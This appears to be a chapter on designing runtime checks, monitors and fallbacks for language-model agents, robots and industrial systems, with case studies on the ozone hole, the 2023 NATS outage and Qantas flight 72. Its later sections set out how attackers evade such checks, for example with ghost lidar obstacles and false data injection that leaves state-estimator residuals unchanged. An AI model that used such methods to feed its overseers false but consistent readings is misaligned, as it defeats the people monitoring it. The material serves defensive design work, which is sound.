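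A correctly worded rule can also fail when pixels are converted into statements. De Gasperis and colleagues count a robot as inside a restricted zone if the area where the two overlap, divided by the area they cover together, exceeds a threshold. A robot that covers 1,000 pixels and stands entirely inside a zone of 50,000 pixels scores 0.02, so any higher threshold misses it. A safety expert would not find this error by checking the sentence "no robot may be inside a restricted zone".

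### Rules from records and demonstrations

Engineers can base a limit on what they know the equipment can withstand. *Developing a Strong CPS Defender* (Hu, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments on a simulated chemical plant whose reactor shuts down if its pressure exceeds 3,000 kilopascals. This limit does not depend on the plant's past behavior, whereas an invariant learned from records does. If the records cover only one summer, a program might learn that the cooling water is never colder than 15 degrees and raise an alarm in the first cold week.

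Hu and colleagues point out that the records usually contain only normal operation, which limits how well a detector trained on them recognises attacks. Sensors also drift with age, so a detector becomes less accurate unless engineers update it.

Demonstrations can supply rules about procedure. Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *OntoGuard*, took successful expert runs from ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science tasks, and looked at the five steps before each action. The strength of the link between an earlier action *b* and a later action *a* is

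strength = occurrences of *b* in the steps before *a* / all steps examined before *a*.

If the strength exceeds a threshold, *b* becomes a prerequisite of *a*. In a genetics task, for example, the resulting rules stop the agent from opening a beehive before the plants are ready for pollination. A language model fills gaps with facts about objects from ConceptNet, a public collection of common-sense statements.

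This method can mistake habits for requirements. If experts always take an unnecessary step just before an action, the method can treat that step as a prerequisite. It also gives a strength of zero to a real prerequisite that always comes six steps before the action. In a task on electrical conductivity, agents with the rules succeeded in 78% of attempts, while a simple agent without them succeeded in 88%. Liu and colleagues think the expert runs showed only one standard way to wire the circuit, so the rules blocked other correct ways.

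They also tested the rules on 200 valid and 200 invalid actions and compared them with GPT-4, an older model from OpenAI, judging from its own knowledge. Their percentages correspond to these numbers:

| Judge | Invalid actions allowed | Valid actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted rules | About 3 of 200 | 31 of 200 |
| GPT-4 alone | About 58 of 200 | 12 of 200 |

The valid actions came from expert runs, so the rules might block an even larger share of correct but unconventional actions.

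### The case for explicit rules and for learned judges

Supporters of explicit rules argue that a rule gives the same result every time, takes almost no compute and shows which condition failed. Bui and colleagues add that a separate program avoids the bias a language model has in its own favour when it reviews its own plan. Liu and colleagues accept that their rules are too strict, but argue that blocking a valid action only makes the agent plan again, while an invalid action may be irreversible.

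Supporters of learned judges argue first that rules are hard to write. According to Hu and colleagues, a mathematical model of an industrial plant takes a lot of time and expertise to build, every plant is different, and sensor data is plentiful. A learned detector can also keep learning as the plant changes. On roads, a language model can flag scenes no engineer foresaw.

Part of this disagreement disappears once we distinguish a rule's source from its form. Bui and colleagues had a program infer preconditions from records of which actions succeeded, and it recovered 14 of their 16 hand-written rules. So a rule can come from data and still be a line that an engineer can read and correct. Rules about rare situations are harder to infer this way, because the records may contain no examples of those situations.

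### Assumptions an agent writes for itself

An agent that writes a program could also write the checks for it, since it knows what the program relies on. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) tested whether such checks work. The agents wrote programs for five kinds of task and improved them over repeated test runs. The finished programs then ran without a language model.

For some of the programs, the agents had to declare the assumptions behind each rule and attach a check to each assumption. At each step, the check confirms the assumption, contradicts it, or gives no verdict. The program raises an alarm once the check has contradicted an assumption at least three times and more often than it has confirmed it.

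The researchers then froze the programs and changed their surroundings, such as what an action does or what a reply from an API means. They kept only changes that left the task possible. A program failed if its score dropped below half of the original. They counted the failure as missed if the program raised an alarm in fewer than half of its ten runs. The table compares the results for programs by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with those for a simple rule that raises an alarm when the program achieves less than half its usual number of successes.

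| Task | Failures missed by the program's own checks | Failures missed by the simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| Seaquest, an arcade game | 52% | 7% |
| Kangaroo, an arcade game | 55% | 9% |
| Adjusting the capacity of an online service | 64% | 8% |
| AppWorld, daily reports from app data | 89% | Not available |
| Craftax, a survival game | 0 of 8 failures | 2 of 8 failures |

In Seaquest, a submarine rescues divers. One program checked that reaching a diver increased the number of divers on board by one. After the change, the divers swam away from the submarine, so it never reached one and the check never produced a result. Rescues fell to zero without triggering an alarm. The assumption being checked was still true, but the program also relied on being able to reach the divers, and no check covered that.

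A check that suddenly stops confirming or contradicting its assumption is therefore a warning. Cao and colleagues measured how often each check did either and compared that rate with the usual range in 20 normal runs. This reduced the share of missed failures in Seaquest from 52% to 15%.

Explaining what the checks were for also helped. The researchers told Codex that only a broken check would call it back to repair the program. For new programs, the share of failures missed then fell from 69% to 6% in Seaquest and from 95% to 0% in AppWorld. The new Seaquest programs checked that rescues kept happening, and the new AppWorld programs compared the answers to independent API calls. Given the same explanation, three openly available models still missed 84% to 100% of failures in AppWorld.

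The exact percentages are uncertain because a few changes caused most of the failures. In Seaquest, five changes caused 187 of the 295 failures. But the agents could evidently have done better. When the researchers called Codex back, it repaired 69 of the 77 Seaquest failures that had raised no alarm.

Adding checks can make a monitor less useful. When the researchers told Codex to record every kind of object and the range of every number, its monitors missed no failures but raised alarms in 99.8% of runs in which nothing had changed. A general monitor that learned from 20 normal runs was more useful, missing only 5% of the Seaquest failures and rarely raising an alarm in unchanged games. But it also raised alarms for 69% of the program-and-change combinations in which the program still worked, because it detects any change, harmful or not.

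### Revising a rule

In *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a language-model agent corrects its own rules when the world changes. Each rule has the form "under condition *C*, action *A* leads to result *Y*". The agent can test a rule by setting up *C*, performing *A* and checking whether *Y* follows.

A new rule does not influence the agent's decisions at first. To influence them across episodes, it needs support from at least two different objects in at least two episodes, and at least one of these results must come from a decision the rule did not affect. This prevents the agent from confirming a rule only through actions that the rule suggested. In one case, the agent learned from bread and lettuce that a fridge cools an object only if the agent holds the object and stands at the open fridge. It then used the rule to cool a mug.

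If the agent cannot establish that *C* held, the test counts neither for nor against the rule. After a counterexample, the agent first narrows the rule to the cases that the remaining evidence supports. If too little evidence remains, the agent stops applying the rule but keeps the record so that later results can restore the rule. The agent retires a rule when repeated counterexamples leave it with no support.

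Wang and colleagues tested this in a grid world where one of three keys opens a door. After 20 of 40 episodes, a different key starts to work, and the agent isn't told. In one of the two main versions of the task, the agent solved 62% of episodes before the switch and 95% after it. In the other, it solved 78% before and 82% after. Without learned rules, the agent solved at most 2%, because these tasks deliberately contradict what a language model would expect. In an easier version, it solved about half of the episodes without learned rules and about 80% with them.

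The method assumes that observations are correct. Except for errors from the program's own interface, which it ignores, it counts any result that contradicts a rule as evidence against the rule. This works in a text simulation that always reports the true outcome, but on a robot with a faulty sensor it could retire a correct rule. The researchers acknowledge that settings with random effects need statistical tests, and that experiments outside a simulation can be costly or irreversible.

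### Why most alarms can be false

A check can have low error rates and still be wrong most of the time it raises an alarm. Suppose 1 observation in 1,000 is wrong. A check catches 95% of the wrong observations and mistakenly flags 1% of the correct ones. For 100,000 observations, this gives:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong observation | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Correct observation | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

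Of the 1,094 alarms, only 95 are right, or about 9%. In general, if *p* is the share of wrong observations, *d* the share of these that the check catches and *f* the share of correct observations that it flags, then

P(observation is wrong | alarm) = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Catching every error would add only five correct alarms, so it would barely raise the share of alarms that are correct. Reducing *f* from 1% to 0.1% would raise that share to about 49%. The alarms from Kang and colleagues' model assertions were right 88% to 100% of the time, so the assertions must have flagged very few correct outputs for each error they caught.

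The formula also shows why a balanced test set can mislead. Half of the actions in Liu and colleagues' test were invalid. If 5% of an agent's proposed actions were invalid instead, only about a quarter of the actions the extracted rules blocked would be invalid. These false alarms matter less if they only make the agent plan again than if they stop a factory.

A second check can filter the alarms. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, it confirms about 90 of the 95 correct alarms and only 10 of the 999 false ones. About 90% of the remaining alarms are then correct, though another five errors are missed. But if a true observation contradicts an assumption that both checks share, both will reject it.

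### The ozone hole

The ozone layer absorbs harmful ultraviolet light. Scientists measure ozone in Dobson units (DU), where 100 DU correspond to a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at normal surface pressure. In May 1985, Joe Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported a large springtime loss of ozone above their station at Halley Bay. NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite had also been measuring ozone over Antarctica, so people wondered why NASA had not reported the loss first.

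The popular explanation is that NASA's software discarded the evidence of ozone loss. *OZ6. The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, a teaching text from the Lawrence Hall of Science, says NASA's scientists had told the computer to ignore readings outside the expected range and found the low values only when they searched the full record.

The statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim tried to trace this story, and his *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990) printed a letter from Richard McPeters, the head of NASA's ozone processing team. McPeters wrote that the software never threw data out. It flagged values below 180 DU as possible errors, because nobody had reliably measured so little ozone before 1983. The team noticed a sudden increase in these flags in July 1984, while processing the data from October 1983.

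The team suspected the satellite instrument and compared its readings with those from the only ground station available to them, at the South Pole. The station's readings were 300 DU where the satellite showed less than 180. But the station's staff had measured at the wrong wavelengths, so the cross-check gave the scientists a reason to doubt correct data. McPeters attributed the popular story to a colleague's mistaken answer in a television interview.

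*The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) gives the popular story some support. The satellite measured ultraviolet light, and the software needed standard profiles of ozone at different heights to convert this into a total amount of ozone. The 21 profiles covered totals from 200 to 650 DU. The software could not reliably process values far outside this range, so it flagged them, which led to what Bhartia and McPeters call a "large rejection of data" over Antarctica. The team then extended the range by extrapolating from the lowest profiles.

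Nobody deleted the measurements, and people did examine the flags. But both the calculation and the check assumed that ozone would stay within a certain range, so turning off the check would not have made the values accurate. RealClimate (2017), a climate science website, likewise calls the lack of a profile for very low ozone "inherently limiting".

New data from the South Pole confirmed the satellite's readings in October 1984. The team submitted a conference abstract that December, five months before Farman's paper appeared, and presented the results in August 1985. The NASA scientists have an interest in defending their work, but the abstract supports their claim that they knew of the low values before Farman published.

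### A broken rule or a broken observation

Consistency-based diagnosis helps explain why the NASA team doubted its satellite, if we treat a rule as one more component that may be faulty. The satellite's readings conflicted with both the rule about normal ozone levels and the readings from the South Pole station. Either the satellite was wrong, or the rule and the station were both wrong. The first explanation required only one fault and was more plausible at the time, but the second was true.

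A third source, the ground station at Halley Bay, could have changed this, because a faulty satellite would not explain its low readings. But the station did not send its data to the archive that NASA used. In October 1983, Jonathan Shanklin, one of Farman's co-authors, wrote to a different NASA centre asking whether satellite data could confirm the low values. Bhartia and McPeters found no record that the question reached their team, which did not process the relevant data until the following summer anyway.

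The pattern of failures is another clue. The satellite showed a large drop over Antarctica compared with four years earlier, but no visible change at lower latitudes. A general fault in the instrument would probably have affected other regions too. This isn't conclusive, because some faults appear only under certain conditions. McPeters noted, for example, that random noise has a greater effect when the sun is low, as it is near the poles.

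It also matters why people believe the rule. The limit of 180 DU summarised past measurements, and no law of nature prevented lower values, whereas a negative amount of ozone could only be an error. If designers record whether each rule follows from a law, a definition or experience, a system can treat a surprising observation as possible evidence against a rule based on experience. Even a law must be applied to a correct description of the situation. Water is conserved, but if a tank has a leak that is missing from the plant's drawings, its water balance will fail even though the level reading may be right.

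When the evidence fits both explanations, the best test is one where they predict different results. An agent that doubts its rule about the fridge can put another object in and see whether it cools. The NASA team couldn't experiment on the ozone layer, so it had to wait for the next Antarctic spring.

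## What to do when a check fails

The NASA team had months to find out whether its satellite or its rule was wrong, but a drone or an airliner has to respond within seconds. A failed check shows only that something is inconsistent, so designers need a separate rule for what the system does next. They use the term *fallback* for the behaviour a system switches to when it can no longer rely on its picture of the situation.

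### The range of responses

| Response | When it works | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the observation | The agent can do without it | The observation was correct |
| Keep the last good value | The quantity changes slowly | The world changes while the agent holds the old value |
| Observe again | The fault is brief, or a different view is possible | The same cause gives the same result |
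| Use another source | The other source is independent | Both sources share a fault |
| Continue in a limited mode | Slower or simpler behaviour is safe | The limited mode uses the same bad data |
| Stop | Standing still is safe | Other people depend on the system, or it is in the air |
| Ask a person | Somebody can answer in time | The person is busy or no longer trusts the alarms |

The right choice often depends on how long the fault lasts. *When Tools Fail* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, includes both faults that disappear on a second try and permanent ones. In one task, a source of quotes no longer worked, and the successful agent switched to another. In a task where recovery was impossible, the successful agent finished the steps it could still do and stopped, while a failing agent passed a corrupted value to a tool that adjusts the temperature.

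An agent that can't tell how long a fault will last can try simple responses first. The robot in *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) moves to a more elaborate recovery step only if the anomaly persists. Pausing and retrying may not clear a false alarm, because the camera captures the same image again, but a small movement changes the view and possibly the result of the check. Recovery steps count towards a limit on the length of the whole task, so the robot can't keep trying forever. *FrankenBot* (2025) similarly handles simple faults with a small local model and sends only hard ones to a slower, larger model.

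*ETA* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2026) combines two of the responses. The robot must get a fresh observation after every action that changes the world. If it repeatedly fails to get one, it stops instead of acting on old images.

### Acting, looking again or stopping

A simple calculation shows when each response is worthwhile. Let *q* be the probability that the agent's picture really is wrong, given that the check failed. Acting on a wrong picture costs *L*, stopping costs *S*, and a second look costs *c*. The second look confirms a real error with probability *d* and wrongly confirms a false alarm with probability *f*. If the agent stops whenever the second look confirms the problem and otherwise acts, the expected costs are:

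- act: *qL*
- stop: *S*
- look again: *c* + *q*[*dS* + (1 − *d*)*L*] + (1 − *q*)*fS*

Suppose a warehouse robot is about to drive through a doorway when a check on its position fails. Suppose also that a collision would lose 1,000 minutes of work, stopping until somebody arrives would lose 50, and a second look from another angle would take 2. The second look confirms the failure 90% of the time when the position is wrong and 5% of the time when it is right.

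| Probability that the picture is wrong | Act | Look again | Stop | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2 | 4.8 | 50 | Act |
| 9% | 90 | 17.3 | 50 | Look again |
| 60% | 600 | 90 | 50 | Stop |

With these numbers, the option with the lowest expected loss is to act when the alarm has less than about a 0.5% chance of being correct, to look again when the chance is between 0.5% and 32%, and to stop when it is higher. The middle row uses the earlier example of a check whose alarms are correct 9% of the time, which is enough to justify a second look but not a stop.

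If the second look always repeats the first, looking again loses 52 minutes, which is always worse than stopping at once. If a stop loses 500 minutes, looking again loses the least time when the probability of an error is between about 6% and 90%. A system in flight may have no way to stop, which helps to explain why Schiaparelli's software overrode its failed check. For an irreversible action, *L* can be so large that the agent should measure first even when an error is unlikely.

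### One flight plan stops the system

On 28 August 2023, a semantic check in the UK's air traffic control system failed on a single flight plan, and the system's response disrupted travel for more than 700,000 people. The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) reconstructs the events. The UK regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), appointed the independent panel that wrote it. NATS (En Route) Plc, known as NERL, runs the system.

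1. An airline filed a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. Eurocontrol, which distributes flight plans in Europe, added further waypoints (named points on the route) and sent the plan to the UK.
2. NERL's software correctly found the point where the aircraft would enter UK airspace.
3. It then looked for the exit point. It skipped two candidates that were missing from the airline's original plan and accepted the third, DVL, because the original plan also contained DVL.
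4. The exit candidate was Deauville in France, but the DVL in the original plan was Devil's Lake in North Dakota. According to the software's calculation, the aircraft would leave UK airspace long before entering it.
5. The software treated this as an error, and the main system disconnected itself so that corrupt data would not reach the controllers.
6. The backup took over, received the same plan and disconnected itself too. About 20 seconds had passed since the plan arrived.

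The rule behind the check was correct, since an aircraft can't leave before it enters. The flight plan was also correct, but the software had misinterpreted it. NERL had asked for software that could handle duplicate waypoint names, and the manufacturer left out the necessary logic by mistake. The software had processed more than 15 million plans before this combination of circumstances arose.

Staff now had to enter flight plans by hand, at about 60 an hour instead of the usual 800 or so in a busy period. Controllers still had up to four hours of stored flight data, and limits on departures kept traffic at a level they could handle. The panel found no reports of safety incidents caused by the failure. According to Aviation News Online's *UK CAA publishes 2023 NATS failure interim report*, cancellations affected about 300,000 passengers, delays of over three hours another 95,000, and shorter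 delays a further 300,000. The panel put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

The outage lasted so long partly because the system kept receiving the same plan. A separate message system held the plan at the front of a queue until the flight plan software confirmed that processing was complete. The software always disconnected before confirming, so every time engineers restored the connection, the plan arrived again and shut the software down. This went on for about four hours, until the manufacturer's engineers worked out that somebody had to move the plan to a different queue.

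The panel argued that the system should have been able to quarantine the plan and keep processing the others. NERL disagreed, saying the software couldn't know whether the problem affected one plan or many, so carrying on might have sent more bad data to controllers. The manufacturer added that later messages can overwrite parts of earlier ones, so losing one message can corrupt what follows.

These difficulties don't require a complete stop after one failure. The software could set aside every message about the affected flight, alert an engineer, and stop completely only if several unrelated flight plans failed within a short time. That would have left one flight to process by hand.

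### A value held for 1.2 seconds

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth, suddenly pitched nose down, throwing almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 people seriously. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) traces the cause to a timing rule.

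The rule concerned the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If it becomes too large, the wing loses lift, so the flight computers push the nose down. The aircraft had three sources for this angle. About two minutes before the accident, one of them began to send spikes, which are brief, wildly wrong values. It probably produced them by putting one quantity's label on another quantity's value.

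For most quantities, the computers used the middle of the three values, which a single wrong source can't distort much. They treated the angle of attack differently because two of its sensors sat close together on the right side of the fuselage. If the aircraft slipped sideways through the air, those two could agree on a wrong value and outvote the correct sensor on the left. The computers therefore used the average of the left sensor and one right sensor, with these safeguards:

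- If any source differed from the middle value by more than a set threshold for over one second, the computers rejected it for the rest of the flight.
- If either of the two averaged sources crossed its threshold even briefly, the computers held the last good result for 1.2 seconds.
- When the 1.2 seconds were over, they took the current average once without comparing the sources or limiting how far the result could jump. After that, they limited sudden changes again.

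The rule handled a single spike, a permanent jump and a steady drift. It failed if one spike lasted less than a second and another was present exactly when the holding period ended. Airbus reproduced the first dive in a simulation.

| Time since the first spike began | Faulty source | Angle the computers used |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | First spike begins | 2.3°, the last good value |
| Before 1 s | First spike ends, so the computers don't reject the source | 2.3°, still held |
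| 1.2 s | Second spike, at 50.6° | 26°, the average of 50.6° and 2.3° |
| About 1.6 s | Second spike ends | Falls gradually towards the correct value |

At 26°, the computers moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, by 10° to push the nose down. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' controls could not affect the aircraft's pitch. A milder dive followed less than three minutes later.

This was the only such case in over 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft. Airbus then removed the 1.2-second holding period. According to the ATSB's (2011) notice on the repair, the new software also detects a source that keeps oscillating and rejects it for the rest of the flight.

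### How much to distrust, and for how long

NERL's system needed a narrower response, because it stopped processing all plans when only one had caused trouble. The A330's computers needed a broader one, because they ignored each spike only for a moment and then went back to using the source that produced it.

In both cases, the return to normal operation was badly designed. NERL's system received the same plan each time it reconnected, and the A330's computers accepted the first value after the holding period without comparing it to any other value. A system that resumes after a failed check should test the new input at least as strictly as before and count each source's failures. It should also be able to resume without the input that stopped it.

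Holding a value is reasonable only for a limited time, which depends on how fast the quantity can change:

largest error = fastest possible change × time held.

If a tank's level can change by at most 0.2 metres a minute, a value held for 30 seconds can be wrong by up to 0.1 metres. Once the possible error is large enough to affect the next action, the agent needs another source or a fallback. This limit on the error applies only if the held value was correct to begin with, because drift that started before the check failed can make the error larger.

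### Backups with the same logic

NERL's main and backup systems had separate power supplies, data feeds and rooms, but ran the same software on the same hardware. This separation protects against a broken power supply but not against an input that the software can't handle. NERL told the panel that developing a second, different program would cost too much. NERL and the manufacturer knew of no air traffic service that used different programs to process flight plans in its main and backup systems. A cheaper remedy would have been to stop the backup from receiving a plan that had just shut down the main system. The manufacturer agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have done this.

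Different programs can also share a flaw. Each of the A330's main flight computers had two channels that checked each other, and a different team had written the software for each channel. But both teams worked from the same specification, so both channels contained the 1.2-second rule. During the first dive, the channels detected a discrepancy because they read the sensors at slightly different moments. Control passed to other computers, which applied the same rule. A different computer was in charge when the second dive began.

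A useful backup therefore needs to reach its decision in a different way, which can be much simpler than the main one. An aircraft's backup might hold the current attitude for a few seconds without using the angle of attack. It does less than the main method, but a misleading angle-of-attack reading can't affect it.

### Keeping options open while a slow judge decides

A moving robot may run out of safe options before it has worked out what is wrong. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, points out that the delay for a diagnosis may cause the collision that the diagnosis is meant to prevent. In 2024, Sinha and colleagues addressed this problem with AESOP, a two-stage monitor with a fast detector and a slower language model. Its planner makes sure that the robot can still carry out the language model's choice once the model has made it.

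While a drone flies towards its landing site, the planner also calculates paths to *recovery regions*, such as a car park or a field, where the drone could land safely. It makes these recovery paths identical for the first 1.5 seconds, the time it gives the language model to answer. After an alarm, the drone follows the shared part and usually slows down. The language model then tells it to continue or picks a recovery region, and the drone can still reach whichever region the model picks. The researchers prove this assuming the answer arrives in time and the drone moves as its equations predict.

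In a comparison of three planners across 500 simulated scenarios, the drone reached the region chosen by the language model in 100% of cases with AESOP, 23% with a planner that prepared recovery paths but ignored the delay, and 15% with one that started planning only after detecting danger. In a demonstration with a real drone, the system diverted to a second landing site when another drone occupied the first. When an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground set off the fast detector, the language model correctly let the landing continue.

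The 100% figure does not show that the model chose the right region. In text-based tests with an air taxi, GPT-4 ordered a fallback for 89% of dangerous anomalies and 10% of harmless ones. It took almost 19 seconds on average to answer, during which a drone flying at 2.5 metres a second travels 47 metres. The real drone used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which took about 3 seconds. Both models are now several generations old, but the guarantee still depends on an upper limit for the delay, and the researchers did not settle what the drone should do if no answer arrives within that limit.

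#### Successors

AESOP needs engineers to specify the recovery regions in advance. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model to look for them during normal operation, for example by marking empty flat roofs. A language model lists likely types of danger beforehand, such as high temperature or injury to a worker. When an alarm comes, the robot compares descriptions of nearby places with this list and plans a path that avoids the dangerous ones. In one test, it treated a ladder as safe but a person on a ladder as a hazard.

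The comparison is fast because it uses embeddings, but its accuracy varied. On descriptions from a simulated boat, a simulated road vehicle and a real walking robot, the best embedding model for each reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on unsafe descriptions and its accuracy on safe ones) of 90% to 97%. No single embedding model reached 90% on all three, and the one that scored 97% for the boat scored 73% for the walking robot. OpenAI's o3-mini, a slower model queried at runtime, scored between 83% and 87% on all three.

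*Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) adapts the two-stage design to ships, where the fallback only has to cover the time until a person takes over. A draft International Maritime Organization code requires an autonomous ship to alert its operator, enter a predefined fallback and let the operator override it at any time. When the fast detector raises an alarm, a vision-language model receives the camera image with several numbered paths drawn on the water. It picks one cautious path or tells the vessel to hold its position.

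In tests on 40 harbour scenes, the model's choices matched human judgement more often than simple rules based only on free space did. The model also kept the vessel farther from fires. Models that answered in under 10 seconds did almost as well as slower models at scene understanding. The whole chain, including a takeover by joystick, worked in a trial on the water.

A moving vehicle needs such a manoeuvre because asking a person to take over is rarely a complete response. Christensen and colleagues cite early experiments with highly automated inland vessels in which operators needed more than 20 seconds to take over, even in simplified situations. On merchant ships, the response can take minutes. Operators also performed worse when they supervised three vessels instead of one.

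More recent systems try to call the slow model less often or not at all. In *Don't Fool Me Twice* (2026), a robot queries a vision-language model only when it strays too far from its planned path, and tells the model what it intended and what happened. This narrows the search to one likely cause and reduces false alarms. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a method, Code-as-Monitor, that turns conditions into code in advance. The code can halt a robot without further model calls, but it misses failures in which nothing visibly moves.

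### Alarms that people stop believing

Asking a person works only if the person takes the alarm seriously. If an operator who sees mostly false alarms responds to only half of all alarms, a check that detects 95% of errors gets a response to fewer than 48% of them. Language-model agents have a similar weakness and kept reporting counts that SilentGuard had only warned them about.

A single fault can also set off many alarms. The crew of Qantas flight 72 received many warnings and cautions, most of them false, while trying to work out what was wrong. Airbus's redesign partly addresses this. Once the computers reject a source because of its angle-of-attack data, the warning system no longer issues false stall warnings based on that source.

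Designers can apply the same principle elsewhere by grouping alarms that depend on one source and reporting that source once. They can also let the system handle easy cases itself, for instance by looking again before it alerts a person. But the system should still record every failed check, because a sudden increase in failures can be informative even when single alarms are not, as it was for the ozone team.

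### Attackers who want the system to stop

An attacker who knows that a failed check stops the system can stop it by sending a false reading that the check will reject. *SoK* (Bulusu, 2025), a review of attacks and faults in systems that combine computers with physical equipment, describes how attackers can create ghost obstacles in a car's lidar data. If the car brakes hard whenever its lidar and camera disagree, one ghost obstacle on a motorway could cause a crash. Nobody attacked NERL, but its failure shows that a single well-formed message can have the same effect as an attack on the whole service.

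If the car stopped only when a second sensor confirmed an obstacle, it would not stop for a ghost that appears only in the lidar data, but it would also have ignored the deer that only the radar located. A graded response is a better compromise. The car slows down when one sensor reports an obstacle and makes an emergency stop only when another sensor confirms it or the distance becomes critical. The attacker can then cause delays more easily than crashes.

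Permanently rejecting a source after repeated failures gives attackers another opening, because they can disturb a healthy sensor until the system drops it. If only two sources are left, the system can no longer tell which one is wrong when they disagree. One remedy is to let a rejected source return after it has agreed with the others for a long time, at first only for comparison.

Quarantine has a similar weakness. If a flight plan system stops after several unrelated plans fail, an attacker can stop it by submitting several bad plans. Counting failures by sender would make this attack harder, because the system could block one sender and keep serving the rest.

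## False pictures that satisfy every rule

An attacker who wants to stop a system needs a reading that fails a check. One who wants the system to act wrongly needs a false reading that passes. Such readings exist in almost every system, and they also arise without any attacker:

1. A check rejects only what contradicts its rules.
2. Some false states contradict none of those rules.
3. These states therefore pass, however well engineers build the check.

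If people wrote a check's rules, then almost by definition it rejects only what contradicts them. A learned judge can flag a scene that breaks no written rule, but the boundary it has learned between scenes to accept and scenes to reject works like a rule. A test for support only adds the rule that every belief needs evidence, which false evidence can satisfy.

A false picture can satisfy every rule because domain knowledge describes what can happen in many situations, and only rarely what is happening now. If a tank can hold 0.6 metres of water on one day and 0.9 on another, no general rule about tanks excludes either level, so a value of 0.9 breaks no rule even when the true level is 0.6. An outdated address passes for the same reason. The exceptions are quantities that the rules fix completely, such as the number of minutes in an hour, and an agent doesn't need to observe those.

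Adding rules does help. Consider a water pipe that splits into two branches, with one meter on the main pipe and one on each branch. The true flows, in litres a second, are (5, 3, 2). If each meter shows a whole number from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 possible sets of readings, and 999 of them are false.

| Rules in force | False sets that pass |
|---|---|
| None | 999 |
| The branches add up to the main flow | 54 |
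| In addition, the pump delivers at most 6 litres a second | 27 |
| In addition, the second branch never carries more than the first | 15 |

The false set (6, 3, 2) breaks a rule because 3 and 2 do not add up to 6. The set (6, 3, 3) is also false, because two of its readings are too high, but it satisfies all three rules. An engineer could add a rule that excludes it, but that rule would cause a false alarm whenever the flows really were 6, 3 and 3.

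### An error that leaves no trace

For systems whose readings depend linearly on their state, there is an exact description of the errors that pass. It comes from research on power grids, where a control centre receives readings from many meters and estimates a smaller number of state variables from them. In a simplified model of the grid,

*z* = *Hx* + *e*,

where *z* is the list of readings, *x* is the unknown state, *e* is the measurement error, and *H* is a table of numbers that describes how each reading depends on each state variable. In the pipe, the state consists of the main flow and the flow in the first branch, and the third reading should equal their difference. *H* therefore has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1).

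The control centre calculates the estimate *x̂* that best fits the readings. It raises an alarm if the residual, *z* − *Hx̂*, is too large.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that this test cannot detect certain errors. Suppose somebody adds *Hc* to the readings, where *c* is any change in the state. The best estimate then moves from *x̂* to *x̂* + *c*, and the new residual is

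(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*.

The added terms cancel, so the residual stays the same. If the original readings passed, the false ones also pass, whatever the threshold and however large *c* is.

In the pipe, *c* = (1, 0) makes the main flow appear 1 litre a second higher. *Hc* is then (1, 0, 1), which changes the readings from (5, 3, 2) to (6, 3, 3) and leaves the residual at zero. The set (6, 3, 2) differs from the true readings by (1, 0, 0), and no choice of *c* produces that difference. Its best fit is about (5.67, 3.33, 2.33), so each reading is off by a third and the residual's size is about 0.58, which a threshold of 0.5 would detect.

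Dán and Sandberg explain in *Stealth Attacks and Protection Schemes for State Estimators in Power Systems* that the test cannot detect the false readings because they match a state that the network could really be in. They add that power engineers had long known that residuals cannot reveal some errors. The result holds as long as the linear model is accurate.

Such errors can also happen by accident. If a shared calibration fault makes all three meters in the pipe read 10% too high, they show (5.5, 3.3, 2.2), which still balances.

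### Wrong labels, missing items and slow drift

A correct value attached to the wrong object is one common kind of false picture. If somebody swaps the labels on the two branch meters, the readings become (5, 2, 3), and the branches still add up to 5. If a laboratory mixes up two healthy patients' blood samples, every value in both reports is plausible.

A check can catch such a mix-up only by using something that differs between the objects. The laboratory could compare the blood group of each sample with the one in the patient's record. If two random patients have the same blood group 40% of the time, this comparison misses 40% of the swaps. A unique identifier on the sample would catch more, provided nobody attaches it to the wrong tube.

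Omissions are harder to catch because many rules forbid something, such as a pedestrian inside a wall, and removing an object from the picture can never break such a rule. Only a rule that requires something to be present can expose an omission. For example, a kitchen should have an oven, and numbered messages should arrive without gaps.

For many objects, no rule can require the agent's picture to include them. A road does not have to contain a deer, so a picture without the deer is as plausible as one with it. In a medical record, an allergy that nobody recorded looks the same as no allergy. A hospital can require staff to enter "none known" instead of leaving the field blank. The entry shows that somebody filled in the field, but it can still be wrong.

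Slow drift can pass even when every object is present and correctly labelled. Suppose a tank's level sensor drifts upward by 0.01 metres a minute, and a check predicts each reading from the last one with an allowance of 0.02 metres. Every residual is 0.01 metres, so neither a test of single readings nor a cumulative sum raises an alarm. After an hour the reading is 0.6 metres too high.

An upper limit on the level may not help either, because the controller reacts to the false reading. A controller meant to keep the level at 0.8 metres lets out a little extra water every minute, so the reading stays at 0.8 metres while the real level falls to 0.2 metres. Bulusu notes that drift can go unnoticed until a controller reaches the limit of what it can do or the system begins to oscillate.

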